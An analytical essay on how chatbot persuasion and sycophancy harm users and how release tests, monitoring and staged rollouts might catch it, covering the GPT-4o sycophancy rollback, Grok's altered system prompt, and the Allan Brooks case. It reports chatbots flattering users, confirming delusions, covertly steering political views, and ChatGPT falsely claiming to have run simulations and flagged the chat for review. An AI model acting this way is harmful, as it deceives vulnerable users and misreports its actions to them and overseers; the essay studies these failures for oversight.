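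These percentages are shares of conversations, whereas q is a share of people, and the two can differ widely. Suppose that each of America's 130 million chatbot users has ten conversations a week, and that 0.51% of all conversations are about elections. If the election conversations are spread randomly among users, about 5% of users, or 6.5 million people, have at least one that week. If each person who discusses elections has five such conversations a week, only about 1.3 million people have any. The number of conversations per user is invented, and the calculation assumes that users of other chatbots behave like users of Claude, which many people use for programming.

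Over a few months, a subject that is rare in a company's logs can reach most of its users. In the eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction, the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, but 60% of the group encountered the subject at least once, and 51% encountered an argument for the chatbot's assigned side.

### Conversations that may distort a user's beliefs

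Persuasion can also cause harm outside politics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they might regret. They used a system designed to protect users' privacy. A small model first removed conversations with almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

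The most common severe category was "reality distortion potential", in which the chatbot confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a typical cluster, the chatbot told users over dozens of messages that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved someone was persecuting them. The distortion usually came from the chatbot agreeing with what the user already believed, and in most clusters it grew as the conversation went on.

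Sharma and colleagues calculated that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind, and about 300,000 in which the user shows signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. But the 76,000 conversations could come from 76,000 people having one each, or from a much smaller group having several a day. As with Rose's diseases, the first case calls for a small change for everyone and the second for better protection of a few people.

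The risk was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion. The rate was less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company that reported only an overall average would hide this difference, and the average could fall simply because more programmers had joined.

The classifier is good enough to show that such conversations exist, but the exact rate is less certain. Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which still allows it to confuse "moderate" with "severe". Because severe cases are so rare, small error rates can greatly distort the count. In 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% is about 1,140. If the classifier wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false alarms. The first filter also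 missed about 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

"Potential" also means that the user may not have believed what the chatbot told them. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for evidence that a distortion had affected the user, such as the user acting on a false belief. They found such evidence for false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for regretted actions in 0.018%. Some users had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who never realise a belief is false, or who only later regret what they did, are unlikely to return to the chatbot to report it.

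Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that tracked only user satisfaction could mistake this kind of harm for success.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. The rate per user was five times the rate per message, so the choice of unit greatly affects the result. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method could change the estimate considerably. Attachment is not the same as persuasion, though it may make people more willing to follow a chatbot's advice.

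### A measured shift converted into votes

None of these rates includes an effect on beliefs, so they cannot fill in the whole formula. The eight-week experiment can, because its estimate is an average over a whole group of users. The hidden instruction moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point towards the side that the chatbot argued, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7 points. For a product with 10 million users who vote:

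net shift = 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100,000 votes

At the ends of the interval, the result would be a shift of 160,000 votes in the opposite direction or 370,000 in the intended one. The data are therefore compatible with a backlash, no effect, or a shift large enough to decide many elections.

The 0.01 in this calculation is the product of q and e, and already accounts for how rarely the subject came up. Multiplying it again by the share of users who encountered the argument, which was 51% in the experiment, would wrongly reduce the estimate to 51,000 votes.

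The calculation also assumes that a company deliberately steers its users and argues for the same side with everyone, so it sets b to 1. The true number would probably be lower, because users who already agreed with that side would have less room to shift further toward it. The experiment did not test such users. An ordinary chatbot with no hidden instruction might have a b close to zero on most subjects, but no usage record measures b.

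Even so, the example shows why the cost model for campaigns doesn't apply to the company that owns the product. At $48 to $74 per vote, an outside campaign would spend $4.8 million to $7.4 million to win 100,000 votes, if it could recruit enough people at all. The owner would only have to add a few sentences to a system prompt, though it would risk its reputation if anyone found out.

### The missing evidence of mass persuasion

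In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) accepts that chatbots are good at changing minds in experiments, but doubts that they will make as much difference in public life as some people claim. He thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view someone already holds is harder still.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for evidence of AI persuasion after the midterms and found almost none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this, so if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns had also used chatbots to text with voters, but in one campaign only 1.7% of the targeted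 voters replied.

Tadepalli adds that foreign influence operations have also failed to attract an audience. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The evidence on text messages is the most relevant to chatbots, and it fits the low response that Chen and colleagues got on Meta. It also helps show why real effects could go unnoticed. If everyone who replied moved by 5 percentage points, the lasting effect in Chen's first experiment, the average shift among all targeted voters would be 0.085 points, far too small to see in an election where the polls were off by four points. Even a product that was used by a tenth of voters and moved every user by one point would shift the overall result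 by only 0.1 points.

The evidence on advertisements is weaker. An advertisement made with AI doesn't answer a viewer's objections as a chatbot can. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to persuasion, so a swing towards Democrats doesn't show that the Republican advertisements had no effect. The influence operations in OpenAI's first report date from 2024, when models were much less capable, though a better model doesn't automatically solve the problem of finding an audience.

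The absence of visible effects rules out large shifts in opinion. If half of all voters had received an argument for the same side and moved by 10 points, as in many experiments, the total shift would have been 5 points, which somebody would probably have noticed. Shifts of a few tenths of a point could have gone unnoticed, but anyone who argues that they happened needs a measurement that could detect them.

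Both essays are strongest against the idea that a campaign or foreign government could use AI to persuade an unwilling public. Tadepalli considers only direct communication and excludes cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The argument from accumulated exposure concerns a product that people already consult for their own reasons, so its maker doesn't have to compete for their attention at that moment. But the eight-week experiment showed that attention alone is not enough to produce large effects.

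### Causes and alternatives outside the records

Usage records show what people and chatbots wrote, but they rarely show cause and effect. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with potential for distortion became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released two new models at about that time, but the researchers could not tell whether they caused the increase. It could also have happened because different people began sending feedback, or because users came to trust the chatbot with more personal matters.

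The records also don't show what users would have believed without the chatbot, so its effect can't be measured from transcripts alone. Someone who tells a chatbot about a conspiracy against them probably suspected it before the conversation started. Without the chatbot, they might have dropped the idea, or found an online forum that confirmed it even more strongly.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to examining one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether the same person had come back with the same fear every day for a month. They expect repeated distortions to compound over time, but they cannot test this with their data.

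Researchers can answer some causal questions from usage records. States hold primaries on different dates, so Free Systems could compare states that voted in May with those that voted later, and estimate that a primary raises the share of political conversations by about 20%. This estimate measures how elections affect chatbot use. Estimating how chatbots affect elections would require comparing voters who differ only in whether they used one, but people choose whether to use chatbots, so users and non-users may differ in other ways.

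## Incidents caused by product updates

Usage records rarely show why a chatbot's influence on its users changed. An incident can show the cause when the chatbot starts behaving differently within hours of a change to one part of the product. Two such incidents happened less than three weeks apart in spring 2025, one at OpenAI and the other at xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. In the same weeks, ChatGPT was convincing Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, that he had made a world-changing discovery. None of these three cases was caused by a model crossing a capability threshold.

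### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months to adjust its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with the April update. In the last stage of post-training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and made changes involving memory and fresher data.

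Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given a new version with those of users on the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They report that the company tested several candidates this way. Users preferred the responses of the winner, known internally as HH, and it made them more likely to come back every day.

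The OpenAI safety checks that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company's release process included no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, and staff opened a chat channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update.

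| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout is complete |
| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and changes the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

OpenAI began withdrawing the update about three days after completing the rollout. It says it discovered the problem through early usage and "internal signals", including user feedback, but doesn't name a particular measurement. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the most vocal users complained immediately. One had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" to ChatGPT, which replied that the idea had potential.

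User feedback thus helped cause the problem, helped the update pass its last test, and then helped expose it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, partly explains this by saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up the first time and find it irritating by the tenth. It is also possible that most users kept liking the update while a minority complained loudly, in which case OpenAI found the problem partly because the minority was right.

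A capability threshold could not have caught this update, because the problem was the model's tendency to be sycophantic with ordinary users. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework ten days before the rollout finished, but the old category probably would not have caught the problem either. It measured how well models could change people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly tells people they are right.

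A release test for behaviour would very likely have caught the sycophancy. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company hadn't run the right tests. Human testers had also noticed a problem, and part of the failure was that OpenAI gave their objection less weight than an A/B test. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good.

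### The version OpenAI restored

Live monitoring worked quickly against HH but less well against its replacement, a restored update from late March known internally as GG. OpenAI described GG as more balanced. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

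OpenAI had received warnings about ChatGPT's behaviour in March, when Altman and other executives got a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

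The difference between the two versions matters for any plan that relies on monitoring. HH was a sudden change, so users could compare it with the chatbot they had used the week before. GG was milder, and once it was the normal version, users had nothing better to compare it with. OpenAI didn't replace GPT-4o as the default until August, when it switched to GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

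Better tests would also have some difficulty detecting milder faults. In later work, OpenAI used a public collection of real conversations from 2023 and 2024 to predict how often newer models would misbehave in actual use. The predictions for three versions of GPT-5 were off by a factor of about three on average. A method with that much error could reveal a large jump in bad behaviour but might miss a 50% increase.

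Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. The goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Grok's altered system prompt

On the Sunday night before the rollback, OpenAI had reduced much of the damage by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that users normally don't see. Seventeen days later, a system prompt edit caused an incident at xAI.

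On May 14, 2025, Grok began telling people on the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about attacks on white farmers, regardless of what they had asked. It continued to do this for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, and Grok provided them and then started discussing the farmers.

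As far as the public record shows, people outside xAI noticed the problem first. Grok answers many questions in public on X, so anyone could see that it was bringing up white genocide in unrelated conversations. Samaa TV's *Grok chatbot updated after white genocide comments* reports that many users shared screenshots. According to SpaceDaily, when one user asked why Grok was obsessed with the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. Grok later began deleting the controversial replies.

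xAI gave its explanation the next day. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said that this violated its policies and that the person had got around its normal review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same kind of explanation for biased political answers in February.

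xAI announced three changes:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review them and comment.
- Additional checks would stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.
- A monitoring team would be on duty around the clock.

The Grok incident supports the premise that a model's influence can change while its peak capability stays the same, since xAI attributed it entirely to a change in instructions. It is much weaker evidence of persuasion, because nobody appears to have measured whether Grok's replies changed anyone's beliefs, and answering a baseball question with a political speech may well have put people off.

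xAI could have detected the instruction by testing the model's behaviour with every new system prompt. A few dozen questions about sport, cooking and television would have been enough to reveal the problem. Testing the model only before release would have missed it, because someone added the instruction later. The person who made the change had already bypassed one review, so the test would have to be a technical barrier that no employee could skip. Live monitoring would have been easier, because replies mentioning South Africa must have suddenly become far more common. xAI has not said whether its own systems detected this before users noticed.

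The new safeguards protect mainly against a rogue employee. Reviewers would approve a slanted prompt if the company itself wanted one. Publishing the prompt is a better defence in that case, because outsiders can read it, but they have to trust that the published text is the one in use. Publishing prompts also wouldn't have revealed the fault in GPT-4o, because that fault came from training.

### Three weeks in May

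Brooks's conversations began on May 6, a week after OpenAI had withdrawn HH. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated New York Times investigation, reconstructs them from a transcript of more than 3,000 pages. Brooks, who was 47 and hadn't finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after watching a video with his son. ChatGPT called his vague remark about how mathematicians model the world "incredibly insightful". By midnight, he was asking whether he sounded delusional, and ChatGPT told him he was "not even remotely crazy".

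He spent about 300 hours on the conversation over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. ChatGPT told him that their mathematical framework could break the encryption that protects banks, and falsely claimed to have run simulations that proved it. It helped him write warnings to security agencies. When almost nobody answered, it told him that people were silent because his findings were so serious, and that at least one national security agency was probably watching him. A close friend and several others also came to believe parts of the story.

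Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero. After Brooks confronted it at length, ChatGPT responded that the work was not real.

It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused. Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chats saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and noted that Brooks had been using cannabis, which can cause psychosis. His therapist did not think he was psychotic. But in the transcript, ChatGPT introduced many of the false claims itself, including the simulations and the surveillance.

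The harm built up within one person, unlike a slight influence on millions of people. It also depended on the history of the conversation. The Times gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and asked each for the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation the excerpt came from. Gemini had rejected the story when Brooks presented all of it in one message, although he may have used a different version of Gemini. A feature that lets ChatGPT recall earlier chats may have made the harm worse, because those chats could still influence its replies after Brooks started a new one.

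### What the classifiers could detect and what OpenAI saw

Adler obtained the transcript with Brooks's permission. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reports that he ran OpenAI's safety classifiers on the chats and that they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. These classifiers are programs that detect whether a message shows a particular pattern. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, reports that more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages tested showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was special.

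OpenAI had already developed the tools, for research with the MIT Media Lab, when Brooks asked about pi. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated analysis on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Ecosyste.ms' *emoclassifiers* (2025), an entry in an index of open-source software, gives March 17 as the date the code's public repository was created, seven weeks before Brooks's question.

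Adler's test shows what OpenAI could have detected in May, but he ran it months later. No public evidence shows that OpenAI was running these classifiers on Brooks's chats at the time, or that any employee read the chats before he complained. In Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (2025), Adler says that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". This inference is reasonable and fits the Times's finding that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for distress, but Adler had left the company before these events. OpenAI did not mention the classifiers in its reply to Nolan. It said that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

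OpenAI did receive reports from Brooks himself, who wrote to customer support describing severe psychological effects and offering the full transcript. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and remembered about him. The second was a general message about chatbots' mistakes. He wrote a third time, with files of excerpts, and OpenAI again did not engage with the details. Eventually, the Times reports, a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards".

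Before that, Brooks had asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, and the chatbot claimed to have submitted several critical flags and marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no such ability. So a chatbot's account of processes users can't see is poor evidence. Grok's statement about its instructions seems credible mainly because xAI then confirmed that someone had changed them.

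A capability gate would not have prevented what happened to Brooks. Single-question tests would probably have missed the problem too, since Gemini answered the one-message version sensibly. A simulated long conversation has a better chance of catching it. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which researchers at City University of New York and King's College London played a user with symptoms of psychosis. Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model tried to slow the user down. A developer could run such a test before every update, though a simulation is unlikely to reproduce a million words of conversation.

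Live monitoring had the best chance of catching the problem. Even without reading any messages, OpenAI could have noticed an account active for 14 hours a day. Researchers on the MIT project had suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the idea was set aside for months, partly because some colleagues considered the study too small. OpenAI introduced such reminders in August. It has since tried a broader method, in which an AI judge reads whole conversations and looks for problems that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI gives the example of an assistant that kept a user waiting hours for work it could not do. ChatGPT had similarly told Brooks that it could work while he slept.

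But the classifier results don't show that an alarm would have been practical. Adler's percentages describe one conversation already known to have gone wrong. An alarm also needs to avoid flagging harmless conversations, where agreement and praise are common too. Stanford researchers who studied chat logs from delusional spirals found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but the most common form was rephrasing and extending what the user had said, and a good tutor does something similar. OpenAI would have needed to know how often its classifiers flag ordinary conversations, and to combine their results with other signs, such as the length of the conversation.

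### How such cases come to light

An incident shows that a kind of harm can happen, but it is little evidence of how many people are affected. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These are only the cases reporters found, and the true total could be far higher. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a support group Brooks helped found has around 200 members. One of them, James, got in touch after reading the Times article about Brooks, so publicity about one case brought another to light. ChatGPT accounts for most reported cases, but it also had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, when its competitors had tens of millions.

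OpenAI's own estimate is much larger, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. This figure doesn't measure harm from ChatGPT either, because some people have psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* also quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

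The cases that became public were easy to notice. HH praised absurd business ideas, and Grok brought up South Africa in answers about baseball. Brooks believed something that another chatbot could dismiss in a single reply. The Times found him through a Reddit post he wrote after he had stopped believing it, and someone who still believed the story would have had no reason to report it.

Users would find it much harder to notice an update that made answers about taxes slightly more favourable to one party. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden instruction made people only slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that slight political slants are rare, and the incidents of 2025 are equally weak evidence that they are common.

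## What a test before release can and cannot catch

A capability threshold would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, but a test of the model's behaviour probably would have. Critics of pre-deployment gates can therefore mean three different things, each calling for a different response. If a gate does nothing about persuasion harm, developers should drop it. If it can't prevent such harm by itself, they should keep it and add other measures. If it measures the wrong quantity, they should redesign the test.

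Tests do give information about a model's influence, as the stable ranking of four companies' models in the 2026 comparison showed. The claim that gates do nothing is the weakest, because it would be true only if tests gave no such information or if withholding a model made no difference.

Good evidence supports the claim that tests before release are not enough. Someone at xAI made Grok push a political message by editing its system prompt. In the eight-week experiment with a hidden instruction, adding a news digest and suggested topics nearly doubled the share of people who encountered the subject. A company could make either change to a model that had passed every test.

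Gates measure peak capability, which is a sensible measure of what people running a fraud or an influence campaign could achieve, because they will look for the most persuasive instructions. For ordinary use, it can be badly misleading. The two models in the eight-week experiment moved opinions 16 and 24 times as far in open test conversations as the hidden instruction did in everyday use.

A developer could try to measure the everyday effect before release. The eight-week experiment compared about 2,500 people, and judging by its precision, a study would need about 16,000 to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 SD. The study would also take eight weeks. That might be acceptable for a major new model, but OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months.

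### A manipulation gate in use

Google has already applied a release check of this kind. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early, smaller version of the company's manipulation experiments. It involved 610 people in Britain, of whom 421 talked with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and 189 read cards instead.

Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both outperformed the cards on most measures. The researchers found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold. Google judged the new model acceptable for release.

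If Google DeepMind divided the 421 people evenly between the models, the margin of error for a difference between them was up to about 10 percentage points. The study could therefore have detected a large jump in persuasive power, which is what a threshold for severe harm should detect. But it could easily have missed a gain of a few points, which would matter for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

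Another test was closer to everyday use. Google DeepMind had a second chatbot play a user with a decision to make, and counted how often Gemini used manipulative techniques. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help the user decide. The test detected this change in the model's ordinary behaviour, but the change did not count against release. The release criteria had no rule for acting on it, because Google's threshold concerns misuse and Google DeepMind judges it mainly by how much people change their beliefs and behaviour. The researchers saw no evidence that the extra manipulation made the model more effective, and they planned to keep monitoring it.

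### One model in many products

A developer tests one model, but that model may end up in a chatbot, a search engine, a writing assistant and thousands of apps built by other companies. Each product has its own instructions and audience. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that a model's success in one domain poorly predicts its success in another, so a good result for a finance chatbot would be weak evidence about a health app.

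Testing a model's peak capability probably gives a rough upper limit on how persuasive the products built on it can be. If testers can't get a model to change minds with the best available instructions, an ordinary app built on it probably won't either. But this helps only if some models are poor persuaders. In the British experiments of 2025, a model small enough to run on a laptop persuaded as well as an early GPT-4o once a second model selected its replies. A threshold low enough to restrict these products would probably block almost every current model.

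Testing the main products separately would be more useful. Google already tries to assess the systems that people are likely to build with a model, as well as the model alone. Google DeepMind has also published the materials for its manipulation studies, so a company that builds a health app on somebody else's model could run the health study itself. The method so far covers only text conversations, but King writes that Google DeepMind plans to extend it to audio, video, images and models that act on a user's behalf.

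### Changes after the test

Companies change prompts, memory and interfaces after release, and their frameworks partly account for this. OpenAI reapplies its Preparedness Framework after "any significant change in the deployment conditions" that means its earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing the weights and adding significant new features. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

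This rule answers much of the objection for weapons and cyberattacks. But it applies only if a deployment could plausibly reach one of the framework's thresholds, and OpenAI has none for persuasion. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT a much longer memory, it might have to check again whether ChatGPT helped people build weapons, but not whether ChatGPT had become more persuasive.

Google has a manipulation threshold, but its conditions for retesting are narrower. It assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google judges capability by such things as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. An update that made Gemini more flattering without improving its abilities, a new system prompt, or another hundred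 million users would probably not lead to a new assessment.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to covering accumulated harm. For models under the European Union's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if a model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". The promise covers manipulation, but there are no set levels for manipulation, so it is unclear how much added influence would count as a material increase. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It can decide against an update if the models' capabilities have not materially changed, even though accumulated harm can grow without such a change.

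Google considers the scale of a release only once a model has reached a threshold. A model below every threshold counts as an acceptable risk however many people use it. For a model that has reached one, Google considers how widely it plans to release the model, how well the safeguards work and how often people have misused similar models. It may also revise its assessment after release in response to monitoring.

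The lower tier that Google added in 2026 would introduce these checks earlier, but it does not cover manipulation. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of GovAI, supports the new tier as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but criticises Google for not specifying who can block a release or when outside experts must take part.

### Other companies' models

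Testing models one at a time can miss their joint effect. Suppose five chatbots each shift 40,000 votes towards the same side, and the limit for each is 50,000. All five pass, but together they shift 200,000 votes. The effects could add up this way only if the models lean the same way, which developers could partly check before release by asking several companies' models the same contested questions. Even if they found a shared slant, no single company would have broken its limit. Lowering the limit for everyone would take an agreement between companies or a law.

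Another objection is that users will switch to a competitor if a company withholds its model. How much this matters depends on how many people switch and how persuasive the alternative is:

share of influence prevented = 1 − (share of users who switch × relative effect of the alternative)

If 80% of users switch to a chatbot with 70% of the effect, the company prevents 44% of the influence. In the second experiment of the 2026 comparison, moving everyone from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Grok 4 would have cut the effect by 37%, but moving them from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 would have cut it by only 6%. Many users would probably stay with the same company and keep using its older model. The gate then prevents the influence the new model would have had beyond the old one's.

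Both companies' frameworks take into account what competitors release. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. If similar models with weaker safeguards already exist, Google treats that as a reason to think that its own release adds little risk.

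This reasoning works fairly well for weapons, because someone who can already get the necessary help elsewhere gains little from a second source. It works less well for accumulated influence. If five similar chatbots share a market, removing any one changes little, because its users move to the other four. Each company can truthfully say that its product adds almost nothing, even if the five together have a large effect.

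### Reasons to keep a gate

The case for a gate is strongest when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model privately, and the company can neither monitor it nor take it back. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises a wider safety margin for such models when the risk is a biological or chemical attack. The same reasoning applies to persuasion. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning a model during testing if the company plans to release its weights. Persuasion testing should include this step too, because anyone with the weights can train the model to be more convincing.

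Even for products that a company controls, monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. OpenAI started withdrawing the worst version of GPT-4o within days, but kept a milder sycophantic version as the default until August. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion may be hard to reverse because the people it has affected may not want anyone to stop it. A company should therefore track the risk long before it becomes a problem. Nobody has shown that current models have such power, and in most experiments much of the effect on opinions faded within weeks or months. But a mild version of the problem has appeared, with some users disliking the safer GPT-5 because it seemed cold.

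Some persuasion also needs no mass audience. A fraudster may need to convince only one employee who can transfer money, and a political campaign may gain more from pressuring a few election officials than from talking to a million voters. Peak capability is the right thing to measure in these cases, for the same reason as with weapons. But most experiments used ordinary volunteers with little at stake, whose reactions are weak evidence of how a trained official would respond. King notes that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to study higher-stakes situations ethically.

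A threshold can also give other people time to prepare. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of results. The formal rating followed on September 1, so the public had 25 days' notice. Software companies can use such a period to fix vulnerabilities. Defences against persuasion, such as public education or new election rules, would probably take longer, so an alert threshold for persuasion would have to be well below the level people fear.

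### Testing what a model does by default

Developers could also set limits on behaviour, such as how often a model flatters users, encourages delusions or slants political answers without being told to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* argues that behaviour is the natural target before release because developers can observe it reliably then. But the researchers found no consistent link between how often a model gave manipulative replies and its effect on people. They had hoped that such a link would allow counts of these replies to replace some expensive human studies.

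A behaviour test is most useful for conduct that is wrong or risky in itself, such as inventing evidence or confirming a user's delusion. A model that passes may still be very influential.

The test conversations would have to resemble real ones. In Google DeepMind's study, the model used more manipulative techniques with simulated users than with real people, so a simulation can exaggerate a fault. A short test can also miss a fault that appears only after hundreds of messages, like the one that led Allan Brooks to believe in a false discovery.

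Checking an automated judge also takes substantial work. Google DeepMind used a language model to detect manipulative techniques. To test its accuracy, the researchers collected 5,401 ratings from paid raters, and additional ratings from experts, on 499 replies. They validated it only for conversations about public policy, so they didn't use it to analyse the finance and health experiments.

The developer would also need to set limits in advance, repeat the test after every update or prompt change, and give someone the authority to block a release. Without that authority, better tests may achieve little. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

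### Releasing to a limited number of users

In a staged rollout, a company first gives a new version to a small share of its users and expands access only if the results stay within limits it set beforehand. Google's framework already has a simple form of this, in which the company may let a small number of trusted testers use a model before the full assessment.

The main advantage of a limited release is that fewer people are affected if something goes wrong. Releasing the hypothetical mass product to 1% of its 500 million users would change about 125 people's minds instead of 12,500. It would also give the company a sample of 5 million people, far more than any laboratory study. A serious harm that affected one user in 100,000 would occur about 50 times in that sample, often enough for the company to find it if it knew what to look for.

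Each stage would have to last long enough for slow effects to appear. OpenAI took the GPT-4o update from its first users to everyone in about a day, but in one experiment the gap in reliance between personal and political conversations took weeks to widen. The company should also choose the early users at random, because enthusiasts who volunteer for a new version may react differently from everyone else.

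A staged rollout could favour the more harmful version if it relied on users' approval and return visits, as OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update did.

Even a well-run staged rollout would miss some effects, because friends and colleagues who don't yet use the new version can still correct its mistakes. Staging also doesn't work for published weights, because anyone who receives them can copy them.

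### Thresholds that combine ability with reach

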